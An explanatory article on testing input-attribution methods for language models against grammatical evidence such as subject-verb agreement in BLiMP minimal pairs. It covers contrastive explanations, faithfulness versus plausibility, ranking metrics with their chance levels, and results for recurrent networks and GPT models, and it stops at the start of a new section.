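# Checking explanations of language models against linguistic evidence

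## What is being compared when linguistic evidence is used to check an explanation?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Large models compute each prediction through billions of arithmetic operations. Anyone with the model's files can inspect every number, but the numbers alone don't show why the model made a prediction. Interpretability research tries to explain why. One common form of explanation is input attribution, which many papers call saliency. It scores each word or word-piece of the input for its influence on a prediction. Several methods compute such scores, and they often disagree. To find out which methods to trust, researchers use sentences in which a rule of grammar determines which word should matter, and check whether that word gets the highest score. They are comparing a description of a computation with a fact about a language such as English.

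### Why *are* and not *is*

Someone asked to supply the verb after *The keys to the cabinet* will write *are*, not *is*. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this phrase in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to illustrate what a neural network has to learn in order to do the same.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates the vectors layer by layer. It then multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for every token in its vocabulary. This yields a raw score for each token, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to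 1:

P(w | x) = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit of v) over all tokens v

Here x is the text so far. When researchers say that a model "prefers" *are* to *is*, they mean that *are* has the higher probability after x, and nothing more. Neither form has to be the most likely next token overall. The two probabilities share a denominator, which drops out when one divides them:

log [P(are | x) / P(is | x)] = logit of *are* − logit of *is*

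So the logit difference measures the model's preference between the two forms exactly, regardless of the logits of other tokens. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) scored six models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using a difference of this kind, subtracting the logits of *is* and *was* from those of *are* and *were*.

An input attribution divides such a number among the input tokens. The easiest method to picture is erasure, which removes a token, runs the model again and records how much the number changes. If removing *keys* eliminates the preference for *are*, while removing the first *The* barely changes it, then *keys* gets a high score and *The* a low one. Gradient methods instead compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector.

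An attribution divides a number, such as the model's score for a token, among the input tokens, and the result depends heavily on which number is chosen. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example *Can you stop the dog from*, which GPT-2 continues with *barking*. Ordinary attributions usually put the highest score on the token just before the prediction, here *from*. This is reasonable, since *from* calls for a verb in *-ing*, but it doesn't explain why the verb was *barking*. Yin and Neubig therefore use contrastive explanations, which attribute the difference between the model's scores for a target, the token to be explained, and a foil, an alternative to compare it with. In their example, *dog* raises the score of *barking* relative to *crying*, and *stop* raises it relative to *walking*.

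When the target is *are* and the foil is *is*, both words are present-tense forms of the same verb, so whatever leads the model to expect a verb at that point, or the present tense, should raise both logits by similar amounts and mostly cancel out. The remaining difference largely reflects the choice between singular and plural. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies the same logit difference beyond grammar, to the mistakes of large language models on realistic benchmarks, with the wrong token as the target and a plausible alternative as the foil.

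The comparison also depends on which tokens may receive a score. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the output and the eligible inputs are specified. His example is a model that translates *The dog is black* as *Le chien est noir*. If every earlier token is eligible, much of the credit for *noir* goes to *Le chien est*, which the model wrote itself. If only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes to *black*. Both are correct answers to different questions. Agreement tests mostly avoid this problem because the model has not generated anything yet. They compare one prediction with one alternative, and every token in the short given text is eligible.

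### The grammar that the tests rely on

In grammar, number is the distinction between singular and plural. An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with the head of its subject, as in *the key is* and *the keys are*. In *The keys to the cabinet are*, the subject is *the keys to the cabinet* and its head is *keys*, so the verb is plural even though the singular noun *cabinet* is closer to it.

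Linzen and colleagues call a noun that comes between the subject and the verb, and has the opposite number from the subject, an agreement attractor. An example is *cabinet* in *the keys to the cabinet are on the table*. People occasionally make the verb agree with an attractor, in speech and in writing, and so do language models. Attractors make sentences useful for testing because they can reveal whether a model simply copies the number of the nearest noun. Such a model would get the verb right in *the key is on the table*, but would wrongly choose *is* after *the keys to the cabinet*.

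To test models on such points, linguists build minimal pairs, in which an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one differ in a single grammatical respect. A model gets credit for a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The best-known collection for English, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (*BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into 12 phenomena. Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a script filled the templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The method has since spread to more than a hundred languages, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026).

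Yin and Neubig used all of these BLiMP pairs to check explanations. The pairs show the relevant kinds of agreement and one restriction that is not agreement.

| What the pair tests | Sentence, with acceptable / unacceptable word | Word that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | A sketch of lights *doesn't* / *don't* appear. | sketch |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Craig explored that grocery *store* / *stores*. | that |
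| Pronoun agreement, number | Many teenagers were helping *themselves* / *herself*. | teenagers |
| Pronoun agreement, gender | Katherine can't help *herself* / *himself*. | Katherine |
| Animacy | Amanda was respected by some *waitresses* / *picture*. | respected |

A determiner such as *this*, *that*, *these* or *those* has to match its noun in number. A reflexive pronoun such as *herself* has to match its antecedent, the expression it refers back to, in number and gender. BLiMP acknowledges that it relies on stereotypes about first names for gender. Animacy is the property of denoting a living being. *Picture* clashes with *respected* in meaning rather than form, because pictures, unlike people, do not respect anything. In each row, the word in the last column is the evidence token, the input token that, under a grammatical rule, decides between target and foil. The first row also contains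 an attractor, *lights*.

Twenty crowd workers each judged five pairs from every set, and their majority vote matched the intended label 96.4% of the time. Individual workers matched it 88.6% of the time, so some of the contrasts are less sharp than the labels suggest. The script also generates some odd sentences, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences in such a pair are equally odd, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also criticizes the sentences for having little structural variety. This matters for checking explanations too, because if the deciding word is nearly always in the same position, an attribution method biased towards that position will seem accurate merely because of its bias.

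Models mostly get agreement right. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on the syntactic abilities of Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. On BLiMP, the median accuracy was above 85% for every agreement category, and the best model matched or beat humans in 7 of 11 categories. But *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models struggle with subject-verb agreement in some constructions that people also find difficult.

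### From testing models to testing explanations

The agreement test began as a test of models alone. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million sentences with a present-tense verb from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before the verb, and had LSTMs predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. LSTMs are networks that read a sentence word by word, and Transformers have since largely replaced them. A small LSTM trained directly on this task made errors in 0.83% of cases. One trained only to predict the next word, as language models are, made errors in 6.78%, and it did worse than chance on sentences with several attractors. Within about two years, others had brought LSTM language models close to human performance on the task, as *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) recounts.

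This design is appealing partly because it needs almost no annotation. The verb in the original sentence supplies the right answer, and Linzen and colleagues point out that one can build a test item without knowing which noun is the subject.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, used the same kind of sentence to test explanation methods. They reasoned that if a network predicts the correct verb number, a successful explanation method should place the most relevance on the subject. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They took sentences that go back to the Linzen data, attributed the logit difference between the two verb forms, and compared the scores with the position of the subject in some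 29,000 samples. This use of the sentences loses the saving on annotation, because scoring an explanation requires knowing which word is the subject, and with this many samples software has to find it.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

For most language processing tasks, people can write down the right answers and score a system against them, but they cannot do this for explanations. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) show a model that reads *U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe* and predicts *are*. Three attribution methods applied to that prediction each distribute their scores over the words differently. Any competent reader can identify *companies* as the subject, but cannot tell from the sentence what happened inside the model.

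Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that are easy to confuse here. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process or, for an input attribution, what the model used to reach its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, an attribution that always highlighted the grammatical subject would convince a grammarian even if the model ignored subjects altogether. The distinction is still standard. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns of explanations that read well and persuade people but misstate how the model decided.

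Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot supply correct explanations to score against. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using human-made labels of any kind to measure faithfulness, since such labels carry assumptions about what the model *should* do. They list Poerner and colleagues' paper among those that conflate faithfulness with plausibility.

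That criticism of the agreement test is fair, but its inventors saw the problem. Poerner and colleagues write that a good explanation should reflect what the network attends to, not what people attend to. In their example from a collection of newsgroup posts, the surname *Kolstad* occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts to an electronics group, so a network that sorts posts by topic has probably learned it as a sign of electronics. An explanation method marked the name as relevant. The human annotator had not, and was probably wrong about the network. Poerner and colleagues evidently hoped that agreement would avoid this mismatch, because if there is only one good way to get the verb right, what a person would point to should be what the model used. Ding and Koehn are more cautious. They classify their agreement test as a test of plausibility and measure faithfulness separately.

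### The inference behind the test

Anyone who reads a match with grammar as a sign of faithfulness depends on a chain of four steps:

1. By the rules of grammar, word X decides which form is correct.
2. The model gives the correct form the higher probability.
3. So the model used X.
4. So a faithful explanation ranks X first.

Step 1 is a fact about the language, and we can check step 2 by running the model. Step 3 is a claim about the inside of the model, and it does not follow from the other two, because there may be several ways for the model to reach a right answer. In Linzen and colleagues' corpus, 68% of the subjects are singular, so a program that always answered "singular" would be right 68% of the time without using any of the words in the sentence. Linzen and colleagues also trained networks that saw only the nouns of each sentence, without the other words that reveal its structure,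 and these networks still got around 95% of cases right.

Attractors rule out some shortcuts but not others. A model that copies the number of the nearest noun fails on *The keys to the cabinet*, but one that copies the number of the first noun succeeds, and researchers proposed this heuristic as a partial explanation of the LSTMs' success. Such a model uses *keys*, so an attribution that ranks *keys* first would be faithful to it, even though the model has no notion of a subject. In *Many teenagers were helping themselves*, the evidence token is *teenagers*, but *many* is also plural and would indicate the correct form just as well. A cue is any input word from which the correct form could be worked out, whether or not the rule mentions it, and natural sentences tend to contain more than one.

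Step 4 also doesn't strictly follow from step 3, because a model that used X did not necessarily use X more than anything else. Compare two openings that Linzen and colleagues tried on their network, *The toys of the boy* and *The toys that the boy*. The next verb agrees with *toys* after the first and with *boy* after the second. The choice between *of* and *that* determines which noun the verb agrees with, so a model that handles both openings properly has to take account of it. A faithful attribution might then give *of* a high score, perhaps the highest, and it would fail the test because the rule specifies only the noun.

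Suppose a model correctly prefers *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*, and an attribution method ranks *to* as the most important word. The method may be poor, or it may be good and *to* did matter most. The grammar of the sentence is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is true. That requires evidence from the model, such as whether its preference flips when *keys* is changed to *key*.

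## How is a grammatical rule turned into a test of explanations?

To check an explanation against grammar, a researcher must turn a rule such as "the verb agrees with the head of its subject" into numbers that a program can compare with attribution scores. Yin and Neubig do this in five steps. They choose a set of minimal pairs, write a rule that picks out the evidence tokens, mark those tokens with ones and the rest with zeros, compute an attribution score for each token, and measure how well the scores match the ones and zeros. Later papers changed the sentences, the attribution methods and the metrics, but kept the steps.

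### From a minimal pair to ones and zeros

In each BLiMP pair that Yin and Neubig chose, the two sentences are the same up to the word that makes one acceptable and the other unacceptable. The acceptable word becomes the target, the unacceptable word becomes the foil, and the words before them become the model's input. For example, *A sketch of lights doesn't appear* and *A sketch of lights don't appear* give the input *A sketch of lights*, the target *doesn't* and the foil *don't*. The rest of the sentence doesn't affect the prediction, because models like GPT-2 predict each token only from the tokens before it.

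The pairs come from five grammatical phenomena, with one rule for each. (Yin and Neubig count 12 BLiMP sets, but their tables list 11.) The example sentences below come from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), which reuses the rules.

| Phenomenon | What the rule marks | Example, with target / foil | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
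| Pronoun agreement | Every input token that refers to the same thing as the target | Karla could listen to *herself* / *himself*. | Karla |
| Argument structure | The main verb | Gerald is hated by the *teachers* / *pie*. | hated |
| Determiner-noun agreement | The determiner of the target noun | Eva has scared these *children* / *child*. | these |
| Negative polarity | The word *even* | Even Danielle *also* / *ever* leaves. | Even |
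| Subject-verb agreement | The subject of the target verb | The grandfathers of Diana *drink* / *drinks*. | grandfathers |

Argument structure here means the animacy restriction. Negative polarity items are words such as *ever* that normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence, as in *Nobody has ever left*. The rule for these items marks *even*, although it is doubtful that *even* is what excludes *ever*.

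Yin and Neubig marked the evidence automatically. They used spaCy, a language processing library with a dependency parser, to find subjects, determiners and main verbs, and NeuralCoref, a coreference tool, to find antecedents. Both programs make mistakes. Yin and Neubig also warn that the rules they designed for BLiMP may not work on other text.

Ordinary text needs more filtering. Arras and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and removed those in which part of the subject comes after the verb, since a left-to-right model predicts the verb before processing that part. They also removed verbs whose singular or plural form takes more than one token, because the test needs a single logit for each form. Some rules, however, need no parser. Ferrando and colleagues added sentences like *After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to*, where the right continuation is *Evelyn* and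 the evidence is the earlier *Evelyn*.

The rule produces a binary vector with a 1 for each evidence token and a 0 for every other token. For *A sketch of lights* it is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the tokenizer splits the deciding word into pieces, each piece gets a 1. Such splits are common enough to matter, since 12.4% of the subjects in the GPT-2 version of Arras and colleagues' data are two tokens long and 85.1% are one.

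### Three ways to score the tokens

The explanation is a second row of the same length, with one score per token. Yin and Neubig made contrastive versions of three existing attribution methods. Below, q(t) and q(f) are the model's outputs for the target and the foil, such as their logits, and q₋ᵢ is the output after erasing token i. The vector xᵢ represents input token i, and ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ.

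| Method | Ordinary score of token i | Contrastive score of token i |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢ q(t)‖₁ | ‖∇ᵢ [q(t) − q(f)]‖₁ |
| Gradient × input | ∇ᵢ q(t) · xᵢ | ∇ᵢ [q(t) − q(f)] · xᵢ |
| Erasure | q(t) − q₋ᵢ(t) | [q(t) − q₋ᵢ(t)] − [q(f) − q₋ᵢ(f)] |

The gradient is a row of numbers, one for each entry in the token's vector. Each number is the rate at which the output would change if that entry changed slightly. In the largest GPT-2, which Yin and Neubig used, each token has 1,600 of these numbers. Gradient norm adds up their absolute values (the L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁), so it measures how sensitive the output is to the token. It can't show direction, so a noun that pushes the model towards the foil may score as high as one that pushes it towards the target. On *A sketch of lights*, a high score for *lights* could mean either.

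Gradient × input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the token's vector and adds up the products. The result, which can be positive or negative, estimates how much setting the whole vector to zero would lower the output. The estimate would be exact if the output were a linear function of the vector, but transformers are not linear, so it can be far off.

Erasure measures that change instead of estimating it. It requires one extra run of the model for every input token, whereas a gradient method needs one forward and one backward pass for the whole input. Descriptions of erasure also differ. Yin and Neubig set the token to zero, while Ferrando and colleagues describe the method as removing the token. Poerner and colleagues treat these as two separate methods, occlusion and omission. Omission leaves the input *A of lights*, with *of* and *lights* each one position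 earlier. Occlusion keeps the positions unchanged but replaces the erased token with a vector of zeros, an input the model probably never received in training.

For gradient × input and erasure, the contrastive score is the ordinary score for the target minus the ordinary score for the foil. Gradient norm requires subtracting the gradients before taking the norm, as in the table's formula. Suppose a token's vector has two entries, and the gradient is (3, 1) for the target and (3, −1) for the foil. Both norms are 4, so subtracting them gives 0, as if the token had no bearing on the choice. But the gradient of the difference is (0, 2), which has a norm of 2.

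### What the foil cancels

A foil cancels the evidence that it shares with the target. This is useful because one logit reflects many features of a word, while a grammatical rule concerns only one of them. In slides that present the paper, Yin and Neubig list some of these features for *barking* after *Can you stop the dog from*: the part of speech, whether the verb describes an action, its inflection, whether dogs do it, and whether it is unwelcome.

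In an idealized case, token i adds vᵢ to the logit of any verb of the right kind, then adds sᵢ if the verb is singular or subtracts sᵢ if it is plural. Its ordinary score is vᵢ + sᵢ for *doesn't* and vᵢ − sᵢ for *don't*. A token with a large vᵢ can therefore rank first by ordinary score even if it carries no information about number. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels vᵢ and leaves 2sᵢ.

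The invented erasure scores below follow this pattern.

| | A | sketch | of | lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in the logit of *doesn't* (ordinary score) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Drop in the logit of *don't* | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Difference (contrastive score) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

In the first row, *lights* has the highest score. Erasing it leaves *A sketch of*, after which the model predicts a noun rather than a verb, so the logits of both verb forms fall. The logit of *don't* falls slightly more, so the contrastive score of *lights* is a little below zero. Erasing *sketch* lowers the logit of *doesn't* and raises that of *don't*, so *sketch* has the highest score after the subtraction.

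Comparing two words cancels out only the properties they share, and some pairs share more than others. *Doesn't* and *don't* differ only in number. *Themselves* and *herself*, which BLiMP uses to test number, also differ in gender, since only *herself* is feminine. *Teachers* and *pie* share little besides being nouns, so the contrast between them can hardly isolate animacy.

### Measuring the match

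Yin and Neubig used three metrics, and three more come from other papers. The table shows the results of all six on the two sets of scores above, with *sketch* as the only evidence token.

| Metric | Ordinary scores (0.10, 0.30, 0.05, 0.60) | Contrastive scores (0.10, 0.50, 0.00, −0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Dot product, rescaled | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Probes needed, counted from zero | 1 | 0 |
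| Reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pointing game, top 1 | miss | hit |
| Pointing game, top 2 | hit | hit |
| Share of positive relevance | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Per-token accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The **dot product** multiplies the explanation by the binary vector, entry by entry, and adds up the results, which gives the total score of the evidence tokens. It is higher when the evidence has large positive scores, so it depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between methods. Yin and Neubig seem to have rescaled each explanation so that its absolute values add up to 1. Their random baseline draws numbers between 0 and 1, so without rescaling it should average 0.5 for a single evidence token, but they report 0.155 on the animacy pairs, roughly one divided by the number of tokens.

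Even after rescaling, the dot product favors methods whose scores are never negative. If every score is positive, an uninformative explanation of four tokens gives the evidence a quarter of the total on average. If the signs are random too, positive and negative values cancel and the average is zero. Gradient norm is never negative, so the dot product favors it over gradient × input and erasure, and Ferrando and colleagues dropped the measure for this reason. In Yin and Neubig's results for gender agreement in GPT-2, for example, contrastive gradient × input had a dot product of −0.02, against 0.53 for random scores, even though it ranked the evidence higher than random scores did.

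**Probes needed** is the number of tokens one has to check, from the highest score to the lowest, to find an evidence token. By the written definition, this is the evidence token's rank, so the minimum should be 1. But Yin and Neubig report averages as low as 0.03, so they apparently count only the wrong tokens that come before it. Lower is better. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

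**Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)** is 1 divided by the rank of the highest-scored evidence token, averaged over all sentences. *Sketch* is second in the ordinary ranking, so its reciprocal rank is 1/2. MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. Moving the evidence from second place to first adds 0.5 to a sentence's reciprocal rank, while moving it from tenth to fifth adds 0.1. A sentence gets full credit if one evidence token ranks first, however low the others rank.

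MRR and probes needed can rank methods differently, although Ferrando and colleagues consider them so closely related that reporting both would be redundant, and report only MRR. Suppose one method ranks the evidence first in one sentence and tenth in another, while a second method ranks it third in both. The first method has the higher MRR (0.55 to 0.33), but the second needs fewer probes. Yin and Neubig's results for animacy in GPT-Neo, the other model they tested, show a mild case of this. Contrastive erasure had a higher MRR than ordinary erasure, 0.52 to 0.44, but needed slightly more probes.

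In the **pointing game**, which Poerner and colleagues borrowed from computer vision, an explanation scores a hit if its highest-scored word is the subject, and accuracy is the share of hits. They count these hits only where the model predicts the correct grammatical number. They also define a looser hit, which accepts any noun with the number the model predicted, even if the prediction is wrong. In *the link provided by the editor above encourages*, pointing to *link* earns both kinds of hit and pointing to *editor* earns only the looser one. Arras and colleagues relax the strict version differently, by accepting the subject anywhere in the top two words. Either way, a subject ranked third counts as a miss, the same as one ranked thirtieth.

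The **share of positive relevance**, which Arras and colleagues call relevance mass accuracy, is the sum of the positive scores on the evidence divided by the sum of all positive scores in the input. It is higher when positive relevance is concentrated on the evidence. Scores of 0.24, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25 on *A sketch of lights* would give a perfect reciprocal rank, because *sketch* is narrowly first, but a share of only 0.26. If the model did use all four words about equally, this evenly spread explanation is faithful despite its low share.

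**Per-token accuracy** treats the explanation as a yes-or-no judgement on each token. An evidence token counts as correct if its score is positive, and any other token counts as correct if its score is zero or negative. When Arras and colleagues tried it, gradient × input scored highest but did only about as well as random numbers, and the other methods did worse than random. They concluded that the metric's assumption is wrong, since there is no reason for the sign of the score to separate evidence tokens exactly from the rest. Other words can legitimately favour the target a little, as *A* does here because it is singular.

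A method whose scores are all positive gets every evidence token right and every other token wrong, so its accuracy equals the proportion of evidence tokens in the input. Plain gradient scores on BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides, had an accuracy of 0.041, and evidence tokens made up about 4% of the input. An explanation that gave every token a score of zero would have a much higher accuracy of 0.75 on *A sketch of lights*, the same as the contrastive scores in the table, and 0.97 on an input of 30 tokens.

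### What random scores would get

MRR has become the usual metric, but its values mean little without knowing how long the inputs are. Suppose the scores have nothing to do with the evidence, and there is one evidence token among n. It is then equally likely to land on any rank from 1 to n. Each rank r has a probability of 1/n and yields a reciprocal rank of 1/r, so the expected value is

chance level = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / n

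If the tokens are ranked at random, the expected reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.25) / 4, or 0.52, for the four tokens of *A sketch of lights* and about 0.13 for 30 tokens. The ordinary scores' reciprocal rank of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance here, but it would be a good result on a long sentence.

The same formula appears in the documentation for *InverseHarmonicMeanRank* in PyKEEN, a software package for predicting missing facts in databases, where programs rank candidate answers in much the same way. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025) derives a more general result for recommendation systems, which reduces to this formula when there is one relevant item and the ranking covers the full list. PyKEEN's documentation also gives the variance. With four tokens, the standard deviation for a single sentence is 0.29, so one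 sentence provides almost no evidence. The average of random scores over 1,000 sentences would rarely differ from 0.52 by more than 0.02.

More evidence tokens raise the chance level, because only the highest-ranked one counts. If two of four tokens are evidence, a random ranking puts the better-placed one first half the time, second a third of the time, and third a sixth of the time. The chance level is then 0.72, compared with 0.52 for a single evidence token. An explanation is therefore more likely to score well by chance when the tokenizer splits the subject in two than when it leaves the subject whole.

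The random baselines in the literature fit the formula. On Yin and Neubig's animacy pairs, random scores needed 2.94 probes on average. Counting from zero, the expected number is (n − 1)/2, so the inputs must have had about seven tokens. For seven tokens the formula gives an MRR of 0.37, and they report 0.38. The random MRR for verbs with regular plural subjects was much higher, at 0.85, because the inputs are very short. In *Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald*, the model has read only *Jeffrey* when it reaches the verb, so any explanation will rank *Jeffrey* first. Arras and colleagues excluded such cases. Averaged over all the sets, the random baseline for GPT-2 in Yin and Neubig was 0.58, so an average MRR of 0.6 in their results is barely better than random.

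Sentence length also varies within a dataset, so the correct chance level is the average of each sentence's own chance level, not the chance level at the average length. The GPT-2 inputs of Arras and colleagues average 11 tokens, for which the chance level would be 0.27, but their random baseline scored 0.36. Half of those inputs have eight tokens or fewer, and these raise the average chance level because it rises steeply for short inputs. Subjects of several tokens also raise it slightly.

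The random baseline for BERT was only 0.149, because its inputs average 30 tokens. Arras and colleagues attribute the difference from GPT-2 to the models' tokenizers and vocabularies. That can explain only part of it, since BERT's input also includes the words after the verb and GPT-2's does not. An MRR of 0.5 is therefore further above the random baseline for BERT than for GPT-2.

A similar problem affects comparisons within one model. Yin and Neubig split their GPT-2 results by whether the model preferred the target or, wrongly, the foil. The split is sensible because when the model gets the agreement wrong, there is less reason to expect that the evidence token drove its choice. (Arras and colleagues score only correct predictions.) But the random baseline also differs between the two groups, at 0.57 for correct predictions and 0.50 for incorrect ones, probably because GPT-2 makes more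 mistakes on longer inputs. A method could therefore score 0.07 lower on incorrect predictions even if its explanations were no worse relative to chance.

One remedy is to rescale the metric. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, propose an adjusted version:

adjusted MRR = (MRR − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

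The adjusted MRR is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for chance and negative for anything worse than chance. An MRR of 0.5 becomes −0.04 with four tokens and 0.42 with thirty. The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. One system that Hoyt and colleagues tested for predicting missing facts seemed to do better on a database of 14 entities than on one of 40,559, but after the adjustment it did better on the large one. In their appendix, they approximate the MRR expected by chance as ln n / (n − 1), which is close enough for thousands of candidates but gives 0.46 instead of 0.52 for a four-token sentence. The exact sum is better for agreement tests and no harder to compute.

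Correcting for chance does not correct for the position of the evidence. In *Phillip was lifting this mouse*, the determiner comes directly before the target, where ordinary attributions tend to put their highest score anyway. On pairs of this kind, ordinary gradient × input in GPT-2 reached an MRR of 0.98. On pairs like *Tracy praises those lucky guys*, where the same rule applies but an adjective separates the determiner from the noun, it fell to 0.35, below the random baseline of 0.41. A baseline that always ranks the last token first would expose this effect of position, because it would get a perfect score on the first set without using the model.

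## Which explanation methods point to the word that grammar requires?

Methods that trace a prediction back through the whole network usually rank the deciding word higher than plain gradients do. The best of these methods varies by model, and nobody has fully explained why. Most of the evidence comes from five studies, published between 2018 and 2025, of models ranging from a recurrent network with 50 hidden units to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. As of late 2026, the largest openly available models have hundreds of times as many parameters as that Llama model.

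### Recurrent networks and the last-word baseline

Poerner and colleagues trained four small networks to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. One replicated the LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, one was a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), and two were hybrids of these with convolutional networks. The comparison included a baseline that always picks the last word before the verb. The table shows how often each method gave the subject its highest score, counting only cases where the network predicted correctly.

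| Method | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 27% | 27% |
| Last word before the verb | 66% | 66% |
| Gradient norm | 48% | 63% |
| Gradient × input | 81% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 90% | 78% |
| Omission | 81% | 79% |
| Occlusion | 91% | 86% |
| LRP | 90% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT | 91% | 85% |
| LIMSSE | 62% | 67% |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's score for its prediction and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. A neuron j with relevance R_j divides it among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

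R_i = sum over j of (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron j, and z_j is the total input to neuron j. Suppose neuron j has a relevance of 6, and two neurons contributed 4 and −1 to its input, for a total of 3. The neuron that contributed 4 gets 4/3 of the relevance, or 8, and the other gets −2, so the shares still add up to 6. At the end, the scores of the input words add up to the network's original score, apart from the relevance assigned to its bias terms.

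DeepLIFT works much like LRP, but it distributes the difference between the score for the actual input and the score for a baseline input, which here is all zeros. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over 50 points on a straight line between the same baseline and the actual input, then multiplies the average by the input.

LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' own method. It takes 3,000 random snippets of one to six words from the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model that gives every word a weight. In another test, they strung together sentences from different documents and checked whether the highest-scored word came from a document of the predicted class. LIMSSE did best on eight of the ten networks, because a few words are often enough to recognize a topic. But it cannot detect a dependency longer than its snippets. In one example, 13 words separated the subject,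 *information*, from its verb, and LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns regardless of their role in the sentence.

On the GRU, LIMSSE found the subject in 62% of the sentences, which is worse than always choosing the last word. That baseline is high because the subject comes directly before the verb in about two thirds of the sentences. LRP's 90% is still good, because it must have found the subject in at least about 70% of the other sentences. LIMSSE could have reached 62% without finding the subject in any of them.

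These networks are now outdated, and the four later studies leave out LIMSSE. They also leave out the last-word baseline, which would have been useful, and compare their methods only with random scores.

### Contrast helps most at a distance

The recurrent networks could answer only singular or plural, so their scores were already about number and needed no foil. Yin and Neubig tested whether subtracting the foil's score helps for language models, using GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

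The next table shows MRR for four of the BLiMP sets in GPT-2. Each cell gives the score for the ordinary version of a method, then the score for the contrastive version. Distance is the average number of tokens from the target back to the evidence.

| What the pairs test | Distance | Random | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner directly before noun | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.41 | 0.98 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.36 |
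| Determiner, adjective, noun | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.48 | 0.58 → 0.68 |
| Gender of pronoun | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.48 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.96 |
| Subject and verb, with attractor | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.58 → 0.62 | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.43 → 0.50 |

The full results for GPT-2 vary with the distance to the evidence. In the seven sets where the evidence is on average at least two tokens back, the contrastive version had the higher MRR for every method, in all 21 comparisons. In the other four sets, where the evidence is usually the last token, the contrastive version had the lower MRR in 10 of 12 comparisons.

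Part of this loss is harmless, because subtracting the foil removes much of the bias towards the last token, which had partly inflated the ordinary attributions' scores. But this can't explain the whole loss, because contrastive gradient norm and contrastive erasure fell below random when the determiner came directly before the noun, meaning that they ranked other words above *this* or *that* more often than chance would.

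The evidence for contrastive explanations is weaker in GPT-Neo, where they did better than the non-contrastive versions in only 18 of 33 comparisons. For gradient × input, the contrastive version did worse on 8 of the 11 sets. For erasure, however, it did better on 9 of 11 sets in both models, and with an adjacent determiner in GPT-Neo it raised the MRR from 0.54 to 0.81. So contrast helps erasure fairly reliably, but whether it helps gradient × input depends on the model.

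The attractor set is the closest to *The keys to the cabinet*, and no method did well on it. The best MRR in GPT-2 was 0.63, compared with 0.49 for random scores. Evidently, a method can explain the right quantity and still fail because it divides that quantity badly among the words.

### Following information from word to word

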